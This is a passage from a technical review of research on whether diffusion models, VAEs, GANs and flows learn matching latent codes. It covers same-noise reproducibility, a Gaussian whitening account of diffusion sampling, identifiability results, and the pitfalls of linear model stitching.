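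GANs and VAEs did not show this agreement. The researchers tested two GAN designs on CIFAR-10 and two VAE designs on handwritten digits, and concluded that these models had not learned the distribution of the pictures well. But the test doesn't establish this, because two GANs or VAEs that had both learned the distribution perfectly could still have latent spaces that differ by a rotation, and the same latent code would then give different pictures.

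Diffusion models come to agree in two ways, depending on the amount of training data. With few pictures and a large network, the models copy their training pictures, which Zhang and colleagues call the memorisation regime. The training objective has a known exact solution for any finite set of pictures, and a sampler using that solution always ends at one of them. Two models that both come close to that solution will turn the same noise into the same training picture.

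As the training set grows, the networks can no longer memorise it, and agreement falls. It rises again in what the researchers call the generalisation regime, where the models produce new pictures. The researchers measured novelty as the share of generated pictures with no training picture above the 0.6 similarity threshold. Agreement is more interesting in this regime because the models produce matching pictures that were not in their training data. In a further test, the researchers trained a second model on pictures generated by one diffusion model. The two had a reproducibility score of 0.80, which suggests that the second had learned the first one's mapping from noise to pictures and not only its general style.

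### A Gaussian explanation

Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, asked how much of this agreement comes from simple statistics of the training pictures. They trained a convolutional U-Net and a transformer on each of two non-overlapping sets of 30,000 face photographs, at 32 by 32 pixels. All four networks turned the same noise into similar faces. Faces generated by networks trained on different sets resembled each other more than they resembled the nearest training photographs, so memorisation cannot explain the agreement.

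They then replaced the network with a formula that uses only the training pictures' mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how pixel values vary together. The formula gave almost identical pictures for the two halves of the data, and these looked similar to the faces the networks generated.

It comes from the best denoiser that is linear, apart from an added constant. Consider one principal direction of the photographs, along which they have variance λ. After adding noise of standard deviation σ, the variance is λ + σ². For a noisy picture at distance d from the mean along this direction, the best linear estimate of the clean distance is λd/(λ + σ²). Putting this estimate into the equation for a deterministic sampler gives

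dd/dσ = σd/(λ + σ²).

The solution is a distance d proportional to √(λ + σ²), which is the standard deviation of the noisy pictures along that direction. A picture therefore stays the same number of standard deviations from the mean throughout sampling. In all directions at once, starting from noise x_T at level σ_T, the final picture is

x₀ = μ + Σ^½ (Σ + σ_T² I)^−½ (x_T − μ).

The table shows this calculation for two directions with variances of 100 and 1, starting at noise level 80. The first might be the picture's overall brightness, and the second a fine detail of skin texture.

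| | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Variance among photographs | 100 | 1 |
| Typical distance of a photograph from the mean | 10 | 1 |
| Sampling multiplies the distance by | √(100/6,500) = 0.124 | √(1/6,401) = 0.0125 |
| Encoding multiplies the distance by | 8.06 | 80.0 |
| Typical distance of the code from the mean | 80.6 | 80.0 |

The photographs vary ten times as much along the first direction as along the second, but the codes vary almost equally along both. Encoding a photograph therefore amounts to whitening it, which means removing the correlations between pixels and giving every direction the same variance. The code keeps the original axes, so the direction for brightness still represents brightness and only its scale changes.

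This explains how models trained on different photographs can agree. Two large random samples of faces have nearly the same mean and covariance, so they give nearly the same whitening. Rotating the whitened codes in any way would also give uncorrelated numbers of equal variance, but the sampler's equation contains no free rotation, so it gives the same transformation every time.

Wang and colleagues tested this account by splitting the data into halves that differed in mean or variance along a principal direction. Models trained on these halves agreed much less. This is stronger evidence than the resemblance between pictures because it shows that changing the statistics changes the agreement.

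However, the Gaussian account is incomplete. Pictures closer to the formula's prediction agreed more across the two halves, but the correlation was only 0.244, so closeness explains about 6% of the variation in agreement. The differences between trained networks were also much larger than the theory predicts. A Gaussian with the right mean and covariance gives blurry, face-like pictures, and the networks have to learn everything else about a realistic face.

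Locality offers a competing explanation. In *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026) built a denoiser that computes each pixel from only the patch of the noisy picture around it. The denoiser compares that patch with the same area of every training picture and averages the pixel values of the pictures that fit best. U-Nets and transformers trained on separate data gave nearly the same pictures early in training, and the local model predicted those pictures with an r² of about 0.9 at its best. The match peaked after about 10 to 30 passes through the data and then slowly declined.

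So the simple models describe what networks learn first better than what they learn later. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026) found in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* that several local models deviated most from a trained CIFAR-10 network at intermediate noise levels. The fully trained networks that Zhang and colleagues compared still agreed with one another, which suggests that they share more than these simple models capture.

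On the Gaussian account, DDIM inversion whitens a photograph, and whitening is a linear map with an added constant. To the extent that inversion does only this, any linear map from the recovered noise to a VAE's code is equivalent to a linear map from the pixels. A successful stitch would then show that the VAE's code depends almost linearly on the pixels, and would reveal little about the diffusion model.

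Whitening also makes the map harder to fit. Ridge regression can concentrate on the few directions that hold most of the variance in photographs, but whitening gives every direction the same variance. If a target is an exact linear function of a perfectly white code with 12,288 numbers, a map fitted on 9,000 pictures will explain on average only 9,000/12,288, or 73%, of its variance in new pictures. This handicap is too small to explain why the diffusion encoder in the 2024 study barely beat random codes, which is another reason to think that its codes did not come from inversion.

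### Where the agreement breaks down

Diffusion models are less alike in how they handle fine detail. In *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, Pavlova and Wei (2025) trained two U-Nets on separate sets of 100,000 greyscale CelebA pictures, each 80 by 80 pixels. They added a controlled amount of noise to photographs and compared the directions in which the two models moved the result. The directions were very similar at a noise level of 1, but their cosine similarity was only 0.55 at a level of 0.001. With little noise, the models' outputs also moved further apart as denoising continued, although they still looked alike.

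The theory of Wang and colleagues predicts this pattern. Low noise levels mostly determine low-variance directions such as fine texture, and models need more pictures to estimate these reliably. With too little data, the best linear denoiser treats such directions as noise and pulls the picture towards the average face. In experiments with faces at 64 by 64 pixels, U-Nets trained on 3,000 photographs produced smoother, more average-looking faces, an effect that disappeared by about 30,000 photographs. Two diffusion models may therefore share a code for pose and lighting but not for hair texture.

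When there are few training pictures, architecture also matters a lot. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained several versions of a U-Net on the same 1,000 CelebA photographs and started them from the same noise. The standard version, which has three pooling layers that shrink the picture, produced fairly realistic new faces. A version with four pooling layers mostly copied training photographs, and one with two produced distorted faces. Using fewer channels blurred the faces, and changing how the network handles the edges of the picture made it place features without regard to where they belong.

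Levine and Weiss conclude that neither the statistics of the data nor the locality of the network is enough to explain what a diffusion model generates. Their results don't contradict the high reproducibility scores on CIFAR-10, which come from models trained on far more images. With 1,000 images, a small change in architecture can move a network from generalisation to memorisation, and there is no reason to expect two models on different sides of that boundary to generate the same images from the same noise. But the experiments show that the training data determine the noise code only when there are enough data and the network suits them.

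The sampler also affects whether the starting noise determines the picture, because many diffusion samplers add fresh noise at every step. In *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026) tested such a sampler, with 250 steps, on two networks trained on separate CelebA subsets. When the added noise was the same, the pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the same starting noise and 0.89 with different starting noise. When the added noise differed, the average similarity was 0.02.

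With such a sampler, the starting noise is hardly a latent code, because the picture is determined by the whole sequence of added noise, which is 250 times as large as the picture. Replacing a fifth of the sequence changed the picture most when that fifth came from the middle of the process, after the rough outline of a face had appeared but before its identity was settled.

Emmerling and colleagues also found high agreement between two models trained on only 500 butterfly pictures each, as long as both models used the same added noise. Identical noise at every step pushes both pictures in the same direction, so some of the agreement may come from the noise rather than from anything both models learned.

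### Same-noise agreement and stitching are different tests

Starting two models from the same noise, with no map between their codes, tests whether their coordinates are identical, which is the strictest of the four standards of sameness. In a diffusion model, the distribution of pictures and the noising process determine the ideal denoiser at every noise level, and a deterministic sampler turns that denoiser into a single mapping from noise to pictures. Two models that approximate the ideal denoiser well must therefore produce similar pictures from the same noise. This agreement is good evidence that both learned the distribution, but it doesn't show that they independently found the same meaningful features.

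Linear stitching tolerates more differences in coordinates than the same-noise test, since the fitted matrix can rotate, stretch or flatten the source space. It is stricter in another way, because it compares models whose objectives do not determine the same mapping. Two GANs can therefore fail the same-noise test completely and still match after a rotation, while two diffusion models can pass it perfectly even if neither is linearly related to a GAN's style space. High reproducibility scores are consistent with the diffusion model's poor stitching results but do not offset them.

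A fair stitching test for diffusion models would fit maps from noise recovered by DDIM inversion, or from activations at a stated layer and noise level, and compare each with a map fitted directly from the pixels. If maps from the noise did no better than maps from the pixels, whitening would be enough to explain their success. If maps from the activations did better than both, that would be evidence that the diffusion model had learned a representation that other generators share.

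## Why would a linear map be enough?

Training does not guarantee that a linear map can connect two latent spaces. At best, the training images determine which images a generator should produce and how often, but not which latent code should represent which image. Two generators can therefore reproduce the distribution of images perfectly and still have latent spaces that no linear map connects. If linear maps do connect real latent spaces well, the reason must be the training images, the design of the networks or the way they are trained.

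### Rotating and twisting a Gaussian

Suppose a generator draws a code z from a standard Gaussian and turns it into the picture D(z). We can build a second generator whose decoder first undoes a rotation Q, so that D′(z) = D(Q⁻¹z). The density of a standard Gaussian depends only on the distance from the centre, so Q⁻¹z has the same distribution as z. The two generators therefore produce the same pictures with the same probabilities, but a picture with the code z in the first generator has the code Qz in the second.

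*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020) uses this argument to show that an ordinary VAE is not identifiable, meaning the data do not determine its codes. This freedom does not prevent stitching, because linear regression can find Q.

A twist is harder to undo than a rotation. When codes are two numbers, a twist turns each code around the centre by an angle proportional to its distance from the centre. Each circle around the centre turns as a whole, and the Gaussian spreads codes evenly around each circle, so the distribution stays the same. A second decoder can undo the twist before producing the picture, just as it undid the rotation.

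If the twist rotates each point by half a turn per unit of distance from the centre, it moves (1, 0) to (−1, 0) but leaves (2, 0) where it is. A linear map that sends (1, 0) to (−1, 0) has to send (2, 0) to (−2, 0), so no linear map can reproduce the twist. Adding a constant doesn't help, because the twist leaves the centre at (0, 0) and the constant would therefore have to be zero.

If the twist turns a code at distance r by the angle kr, the best linear map explains a share |E[½r²·exp(ikr)]|² of the variance in the original codes, where E is the average over the Gaussian.

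| Turn per unit of distance | Variance explained by the best linear map |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 57° (1 radian) | 63% |
| 90° | 32% |
| 180° | 1% |

The same construction works in larger spaces. We can split a code of 512 numbers into 256 pairs and twist each pair separately. The two generators would still produce exactly the same pictures, but a linear map between their codes would explain only 1% of the variance. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) describes an older version for codes spread evenly over a cube, in which the rotation falls to zero before it reaches the edge.

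If two generators with decoders f₁ and f₂ produce the same distribution of pictures, the map f₂⁻¹∘f₁ converts the first generator's codes into the second's. In *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2023) prove that a map is a possible conversion exactly when it has this form for some pair of permitted decoders and turns one permitted latent distribution into another. The theorem assumes that different codes always give different pictures and that all permitted decoders can produce the same set of pictures.

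When the latent distribution is a fixed Gaussian and the decoders are linear, only rotations and reflections meet both conditions. If the decoders are unrestricted, the twist meets them too. In StyleGAN's W space, training also shapes the latent distribution, so the second condition excludes even less. Guaranteeing a linear match therefore requires restricting the decoders, the latent distribution or both.

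### Assumptions that rule out the twist

Extra information about each picture can restrict the latent distribution. Suppose both generators draw codes for unsmiling faces from a Gaussian centred at (0, 0) and codes for smiling faces from one centred at (2, 0). The twist preserves the first distribution but spreads the second around (0, 0), so the twist no longer meets the conditions.

Khemakhem and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the codes of two perfect models match up to a linear map after a separate function has adjusted each coordinate. The distribution of the codes must depend on an observed variable, such as a class label, that takes enough distinct values. Given this variable, the coordinates must be independent, and each must follow a distribution from a broad class called the exponential family. Different codes must also give different pictures. If the coordinates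 are Gaussian and the label changes only their means, no adjustment is needed, and a linear map plus a constant is enough.

For a 64-number code, this simplest case needs at least 65 different label values. Combinations of CelebA's 40 attributes could supply them, but the generators in both stitching studies were trained without labels, so the theorem does not cover them.

*Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) restricts the decoder instead. It assumes that the codes come from a mixture of Gaussians and that the decoder is piecewise affine, meaning it divides the latent space into regions and applies one linear map plus a constant in each. Networks built from the common ReLU unit, which replaces negative values with zero, have this form. If the decoder is also continuous and never produces the same picture from two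 different codes, the data determine the codes up to a linear map plus a constant.

In the special case of a plain VAE with a single standard Gaussian, the latent space is determined up to a rotation or reflection. The twist bends straight lines everywhere, so a piecewise-affine decoder cannot compensate for it exactly. Kivva and colleagues give counterexamples showing that the guarantee fails if either the Gaussian mixture or the piecewise-affine decoder is removed.

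However, a ReLU network with enough small regions can approximate the twist very closely. Two such networks could produce almost the same distribution of pictures and still have codes that no linear map connects well. The theorem does not rule this out, because it applies only when the distributions match exactly. Kivva and colleagues also note that their results concern the true likelihood, while a VAE maximises only a lower bound on it, and they leave finite training sets to future work. The theorem does not cover StyleGAN, because its style vector multiplies the internal features at every layer.

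Decoders that preserve distances give a more robust guarantee. At distance 1 from the centre, the half-turn twist stretches the latent space by a factor of 3.4 in one direction and squeezes it by the same factor in another, so a decoder that undoes the twist cannot preserve distances if the original decoder does. Buchholz and colleagues quote the general principle that if a smooth map acts as a rotation or reflection near every point, it must be a single rotation or reflection plus a shift.

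*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) proves an approximate version for repeated trainings of one model. The proof assumes that every perfectly trained copy gives the same reconstructions and that the decoder changes small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. The copies' codes then match up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most a constant times √(2L + L²). That square root is 0.14 if distances change by up to 1%, and 0.46 if they change by up to 10%.

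This result allows for small departures from its ideal case, but face decoders may be far from it. In Asperti and Tonelli's Split-VAE, a small minority of the coordinates accounted for most of the effect on reconstructions, so equal steps in different coordinates change the image by very different amounts. The theorem also does not cover a VAE paired with a GAN, because their training objectives differ.

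### Distances measured through the decoder

Some properties of a latent space are the same in every perfect model, even if the coordinates are not. One is the distance between two codes, as defined in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues, 2025). The length of a path between the codes is the total change in the decoded picture along it, and the distance is the length of the shortest path.

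A twist turns a straight path into a spiral, but the second decoder produces the same sequence of pictures along the spiral, so the path's measured length stays the same. Syrota and colleagues prove that the data determine these distances, as well as angles and volumes measured in the same way. They assume that the latent space is bounded, that each decoder is smooth and gives different codes different pictures, and that a small step in any direction changes the picture. The two models must also cover the same set of pictures.

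The data can determine straight-line distances between codes only if the decoder's pictures form a flat surface. A rolled-up sheet of paper counts as flat in this sense, because rolling doesn't stretch it. If the surface is flat, the codes of two perfect models can differ only by rotations, reflections and shifts.

To test the theory, Syrota and colleagues trained 30 VAEs on CelebA with different random starts and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test faces in each. Distances measured through the decoder varied significantly less between models than straight-line distances did. An ordinary VAE may decode two codes to the same picture, so these models were not guaranteed to meet all the theory's assumptions. Because a rotation preserves straight-line distances, their variation is evidence against an exact rotation between the trained spaces. A general linear map can change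 distances, so it could still fit well.

### When models are only nearly equal

Real generators never match a distribution perfectly, so it also matters whether models with nearly equal distributions have nearly equivalent codes. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, show that this isn't guaranteed for a different class of models. In this class, a network turns an input x into a vector f(x), each possible output y has its own vector g(y), and the probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). The class includes standard image classifiers and many language models, but it doesn't cover the latent codes of VAEs, GANs, flows or diffusion models.

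If two models in this class assign exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors span the whole space, a linear map connects their representations. Assigning nearly the same probabilities doesn't guarantee this. Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of models that agree on the most likely output but place the groups of inputs in a different order around the centre. Lengthening the output vectors raises the probability of the most likely output in both models and shrinks all the others towards zero. The two models then assign almost the same probabilities, but their representations remain as different as before.

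In their demonstration, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two such models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the vector length grew from 3 to 18. But the average canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map connects two representations perfectly, never rose above 0.001.

The researchers found a milder version of this in trained networks. Two classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation between them was only 0.55. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other between cars and horses. In separate experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations, so network size may explain some of the similarity that the theory does not guarantee.

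A newer result is more encouraging, but it depends on a much simpler decoder. *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions* (Cui and Xu, 2026) studies models with yes-or-no outputs, each of which depends on a single weighted sum of the latent numbers. If the latent distribution is unrestricted, the data almost never determine the weights exactly. But as the number of outputs grows, the ambiguity beyond linear maps and shifts shrinks faster than any inverse power of that number.

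Having thousands of pixels doesn't rule out the twist in an image generator, because a flexible decoder can undo the twist before producing any pixels.

### Reasons for a linear match in practice

One possible reason is that the generators learned from photographs with the same means and covariances. Suppose two linear encoders keep only the 64 principal directions along which the photographs vary most. If the columns of P are those directions and x is a photograph minus the average, the encoders' codes are a = APᵀx and b = BPᵀx, for some invertible matrices A and B. Then b = BA⁻¹a, so a linear map converts one code into the other exactly, even if the encoders arrange their coordinates differently. Training an encoder to minimise squared pixel error favours keeping these directions, because discarding them would increase the error most. According to the Gaussian account of diffusion sampling,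 these means and covariances also shape a diffusion model's noise codes.

Asperti and Tonelli's results only partly fit this account. If the Split-VAE kept the first 150 principal directions and the basic VAE only the first 64, a linear map could recover the smaller code perfectly from the larger one, but not the reverse. The map from the Split-VAE to the basic VAE did have a smaller latent error than the reverse map, but its error was well above zero, so shared principal directions cannot fully explain the results.

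Another possible reason applies only to VAEs. Their encoders add separate random noise to each coordinate, so some arrangements of the codes give a lower training loss than others. Let ℓᵢ be the rate at which the picture changes with coordinate i. Noise of size σᵢ then adds about σᵢ²ℓᵢ² to the squared error, while the Kullback–Leibler term adds roughly −log σᵢ, which grows as the noise shrinks. The loss is lowest when σᵢ is proportional to 1/ℓᵢ, and this minimum rises with Σ log ℓᵢ.

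Among arrangements in which a small block of latent space corresponds to the same volume of pictures, the sum is smallest when different coordinates change the picture in perpendicular directions. The twist preserves volume but shears the space, so these directions are no longer perpendicular and the sum increases. Training a VAE therefore discourages the twist, even though the twist would not change the distribution of its pictures.

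*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) uses this kind of cost function to detect arrangements that fit the data but mix the original factors, and shows that it is above zero for a large class of them. Buchholz and colleagues prove that if a decoder has perpendicular directions, they cannot all stay perpendicular while the interior of its latent space is gradually twisted. They leave open whether perpendicular directions determine the codes completely.

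The noise also affects which way the axes point. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (Santamaria, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits Rolinek and colleagues (2019) with the finding that separate noise aligns a VAE's axes with the local principal directions of the data. Linear stitching doesn't require aligned axes, because the map can rotate them. The absence of shear helps it more. A GAN has no noisy encoder, so this explanation can't account for a match between a VAE and a GAN.

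A third possible reason is that the encoders are nearly linear. If each of two encoders approximately multiplies the pixels by a fixed matrix, their codes will be nearly linearly related wherever they retain the same information. A GAN has no encoder, so its generator would have to be nearly linear instead.

### How close to linear are current encoders?

Santamaria and colleagues tested this in October 2026, while studying how VAEs represent colour. They measured the VAEs of five text-to-image systems: Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, SD3, FLUX and FLUX.2. These VAEs compress a picture into a grid of codes with 4 to 32 numbers at each position, and another model generates new grids. The face VAEs in the stitching studies instead encode a whole face as a single list of numbers.

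The researchers fitted one matrix from pictures to codes and another from codes to reconstructed pictures. When they replaced the encoder, the decoder or both with these matrices, the approximation reproduced on average about 65% of the VAE's actual output.

| Part replaced by a matrix | 64-by-64 pictures | 16-by-16 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | 71% | 72% |
| Encoder only | 66% | 40% |
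| Decoder only | 73% | 60% |

The 65% figure probably understates the fit compared with the shares of variance given for the face generators, because Santamaria and colleagues base it on the root-mean-square error. If the share is 1 minus the relative error, 65% means a relative error of 35%, or about 12% after squaring. This matches their statement that the linear approximations reconstruct the original pictures with an error of about 12% of the pictures' energy.

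All these scores measure the output picture, so they don't directly show how well a matrix predicts the codes. Squared pixel error also gives most weight to broad areas of brightness and colour, so a picture can score well even if it has lost fine detail.

The average also combines very different scores for individual models. When only the encoder was replaced, the score on 16-by-16 pictures was 68% for FLUX but −3% for SD3, whose approximation was slightly worse than a uniform grey picture. The encoders of current VAEs are therefore not all close to linear under the same conditions.

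The results for colour were more consistent. In all five VAEs, light against dark and two pairs of opposing colours are among the patterns to which the linear approximation responds most strongly. Adding a constant to one of the numbers at every grid position shifted the colour of the decoded picture in a consistent direction. Small shifts left the content intact, but large ones also changed edges and textures.

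The researchers attribute the shared colour structure to the statistics of natural photographs, in which brightness and two colour contrasts vary largely independently. They also trained small autoencoders with only three numbers at each position. In both the VAE and a plain autoencoder, one number controlled brightness and the other two controlled the colour contrasts, which supports this explanation. The VAE's noise could explain why its numbers align with these properties, but the plain autoencoder has no noise and its objective favours no particular orientation.

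Santamaria and colleagues found that different VAEs share some coarse structure, but they did not fit maps between the VAEs' latent spaces. Stitching could still fail on the shapes and textures that distinguish one object from another.

### What should happen with more varied pictures?

The three explanations make different predictions for photographs more varied than aligned faces.

| Explanation | Generators that should match | What a linear map should preserve |
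|---|---|---|
| Shared means and covariances | Any that keep the main directions of variation | Brightness, colour and broad layout |
| Separate noise in each coordinate | VAEs with each other | Small changes around one kind of picture |
| Nearly linear encoders | Any whose encoders stay nearly linear on these pictures | Features that a weighted sum of pixels can measure |

The explanation from means and covariances suits aligned faces unusually well. Because the features are in fixed places, one pattern of pixel changes can represent a smile, and one principal direction can capture hair colour or the direction of the light. In general photographs, a dog can appear anywhere and at any size. If every position is equally likely, the principal directions are waves of brightness and colour across the whole picture, and none of them represents a dog. A linear map should then preserve a picture's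 colours and rough composition but often lose the objects.

The noise added separately to each latent coordinate constrains a VAE's codes only locally, through the effect of small steps around each picture. Faces and landscapes differ in the main ways they vary, so two VAEs might match well on each kind of picture but need a different matrix for each. A single map fitted to both would then do worse. This mechanism would not help maps that involve a GAN.

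If linear maps work mainly because the encoders are nearly linear, a stitch should work better when both encoders are closer to linear on the pictures used. On the 16-by-16 pictures, for example, maps between FLUX and FLUX.2 should work much better than maps between either of them and SD3. This is easy to test because all five VAEs are already trained.

The existing experiments don't settle which explanation is right. The autoencoders that Maiorca and colleagues stitched on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had the same architecture and training data, so either shared statistics or similar, nearly linear encoders could explain why the stitching worked. The poor results of the VAE encoder in the 2024 study show that separate noise is not enough for a linear map to work well.

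Near-linearity could explain the flow encoder's success in that study if the trained flow stayed close to its nearly linear starting point.

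## Does a successful stitch show that models converge?

A successful stitch is evidence of convergence only if the stitched models have similar representations and this similarity grows as models improve. Experiments with image classifiers show that stitching can succeed between representations that have little in common. The studies of image generators used a safer fitting method, but they lacked important controls and did not measure how similarity changes as generators improve.

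### Layers that stitch too well

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small classifiers with 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10. They stitched the networks in all 256 ordered pairs, joining every block of layers in one to every block in the other. They trained each stitching layer to make the hybrid output the correct label, a method called task loss matching.

A layer stitched well to almost any layer at an earlier relative depth, though the researchers had expected it to match only layers at about the same depth. For example, a layer three quarters of the way through one network could feed into a point a quarter of the way through another, and the hybrid still classified pictures accurately. Stitches from early layers to much later ones did worse.

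The researchers suggest two explanations. A late layer may still hold enough information for the hybrid, which only has to name the object. Alternatively, the stitching layer may produce internal values that lead to the right label but that the receiving network would never compute from a real picture. To test the second explanation, they compared these values with the receiving network's own. They were usually further from the network's own values than those from a stitch trained by direct matching, but the gap was too small and inconsistent to settle the question.

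Balogh and Jelasity found clearer evidence of such unnatural values. They began by searching a network for the layer most similar to one of its own layers, a very easy test because the right answer is the layer itself. They also looked for the corresponding layer in a second network with the same architecture but different starting weights. The table shows how often each method found the right layer in two kinds of classifier, ResNet-18 and the small vision transformer ViT-Ti. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two layers' full tables of similarities between pictures, without any stitching.

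| Method | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT-Ti | Other network, ResNet-18 | Other network, ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Task loss matching | 63.75% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |

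Task loss matching often rated a different layer as more similar to a given layer than that layer was to itself. This is partly because many hybrids performed about as well as the intact network, so tiny differences in accuracy could decide the ranking. But a measure that gives such different layers nearly the same score is not useful for judging similarity.

### Codes that the target model never uses

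To find the cause, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to distinguish its normal internal values from abnormal ones. In many cases, the detector perfectly separated the values produced by task loss matching from the layer's own values. This sometimes happened even when they stitched a layer to itself and started training from the ideal solution, which leaves every value unchanged. Training had moved away from that solution.

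If a classifier computes ten class scores as weighted sums of the 512 values in a layer, at least 502 independent directions in that layer have no effect on the scores. A stitching layer can move the values any distance along these directions without changing the label. It can also push the values far beyond their normal range in a direction that raises one class's score well above the others.

Latent regression, a form of direct matching, largely avoids this problem because it penalises every departure from the target model's own codes, even those that don't affect the picture. Balogh and Jelasity found that direct matching produced normal values whenever it indicated high similarity. They also tested whether similarity scores fall as a representation loses useful information. They removed more and more dimensions from a layer and compared changes in each score with changes in the accuracy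 of linear probes. The rank correlation was 0.86 to 0.92 for direct matching scored by accuracy, compared with 0.63 to 0.90 for CKA.

Direct matching can still produce unusual codes when the fit is poor. If a model's codes follow a standard Gaussian in 512 dimensions, their distance from the centre averages about 22.6 units, with a standard deviation of 0.7. A regression that explains half of their variance produces codes about 16 units from the centre, where the model almost never draws one. The decoder may still turn such a code into an ordinary face, but the latent error would reveal the problem, which is a reason to report it alongside the picture scores.

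Direct matching can also be too strict because it penalises errors in directions that don't affect the later layers' output, as Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) point out in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*.

### Stitching random noise into a classifier

A stitch may give the right output even when it joins representations of very different things. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched classifiers with very different biases. They also successfully stitched models trained on other tasks and other types of data into classifiers of handwritten digits and photographs. Clustered random noise also worked as a source.

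The noise result is easier to explain if each class of picture has its own cluster, so that the noise identifies the class and nothing else. A linear map with a constant term can send ten cluster centres to any ten targets if the centres are in general position in at least nine dimensions. Here the map only has to send each centre to a point that the receiving network classifies correctly. The hybrid therefore gets the label right even though the source contains nothing about the object's shape or colour.

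Reconstructing an image is much harder than classifying it. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that if two representations carry the same information about a detailed task, they also carry the same information about any coarser task derived from it. Reconstructing the input is the most detailed task. Naming one of ten equally common classes takes only 3.3 bits of information, far too few to identify a particular face. A stitched generator that reproduces the particular face is therefore much stronger evidence of convergence than a stitched classifier that outputs the right label.

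How much stronger depends on what counts as success. When Badrinath and colleagues stitched encoders to the GAN, they described the results as preserving characteristics such as age, hair and skin colour, and expression. CelebA's 40 labels cover many of these characteristics. A map fitted from the labels alone might therefore make the GAN produce a face with the right characteristics, even though the labels describe each person in at most 40 bits. Using the labels in place of an encoder's latent code would show how much more a real encoder contributes.

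### Why stitching has to work both ways

Almudévar and Ortega also show that a stitch in one direction isn't enough. Two representations Z₁ and Z₂ carry the same information about a target Y only if

I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = 0 and I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0,

where I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) is the information that Z₂ adds about Y for someone who already knows Z₁. A perfect stitch from Z₁ to Z₂ establishes only that Z₂ adds nothing. For example, one layer of a network always stitches perfectly to the next if the map can be as complex as the layer between them, because that layer is itself the map. The reverse stitch fails if the layer discards information.

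For classifiers, they divide the hybrid's accuracy by that of the intact receiving network, do the same in the other direction, and keep the lower ratio. A similar score for generators can use the share of pixel variance that each model accounts for. The table gives this score, calculated from the errors Asperti and Tonelli reported, again with the average face as the baseline. A score of 1 means the stitched model reproduces photographs as well as the target model does on its own.

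| Pair | First model to second | Second model to first | Two-way score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two VAEs | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Two Split-VAEs | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| VAE and Split-VAE | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Two GANs | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| VAE and GAN | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Split-VAE and GAN | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The scores for pairs of the same model are averages over training runs, so they are the same in both directions. The two GANs match much better on this scale than on raw picture error, because the GAN reproduces photographs poorly even without stitching. The pairs with different training objectives have the lowest scores. In both of these pairs, the map from the GAN is weaker than the map to it, which may be due to the GAN's inversion errors.

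The two-way requirement leaves little evidence in the 2024 study. Of the six pairs formed by the VAE, VQ-VAE, flow and diffusion model, only the flow and VQ-VAE pair has two models that worked well as encoders. Every other pair includes an encoder that barely outperformed random codes. The GAN could add more pairs, but its results come from generated faces.

A successful map in one direction can be weak evidence that two models converge. The flow's code contains the whole picture, so a map from it to any encoder's code always exists if the map doesn't have to be linear. If a linear map also works well, weighted sums of the flow's numbers can extract the information in the other model's code, but the two models may still arrange their codes differently.

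The map from the VQ-VAE to the flow is a better test of what the two models share. But if the flow were perfectly trained, its 12,288 latent numbers would be uncorrelated and have equal variance, so a linear map from the VQ-VAE's 768 numbers could explain at most 6.25% of that variance (768/12,288). The stitched flow could still produce a recognisable copy of the face if the picture depended mostly on the directions the map captured. The two models would then share a small but visually important part of the flow's latent space.

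Athanasiadis and colleagues propose a different check on what the source network ignores. They start from random noise and create pictures that the source network represents almost exactly as it represents real photographs. They train the stitching layer on these pictures and test it on real ones. If the receiving network relies on details that the source network ignores, the artificial pictures will mislead it during training and the stitch will do worse. With this method, networks that relied on different visual cues no longer appeared so similar.

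The same check could expose differences between two VAEs, because many pictures can share one VAE code. It would reveal much less about a flow, because no two pictures have exactly the same flow code.

### The missing controls

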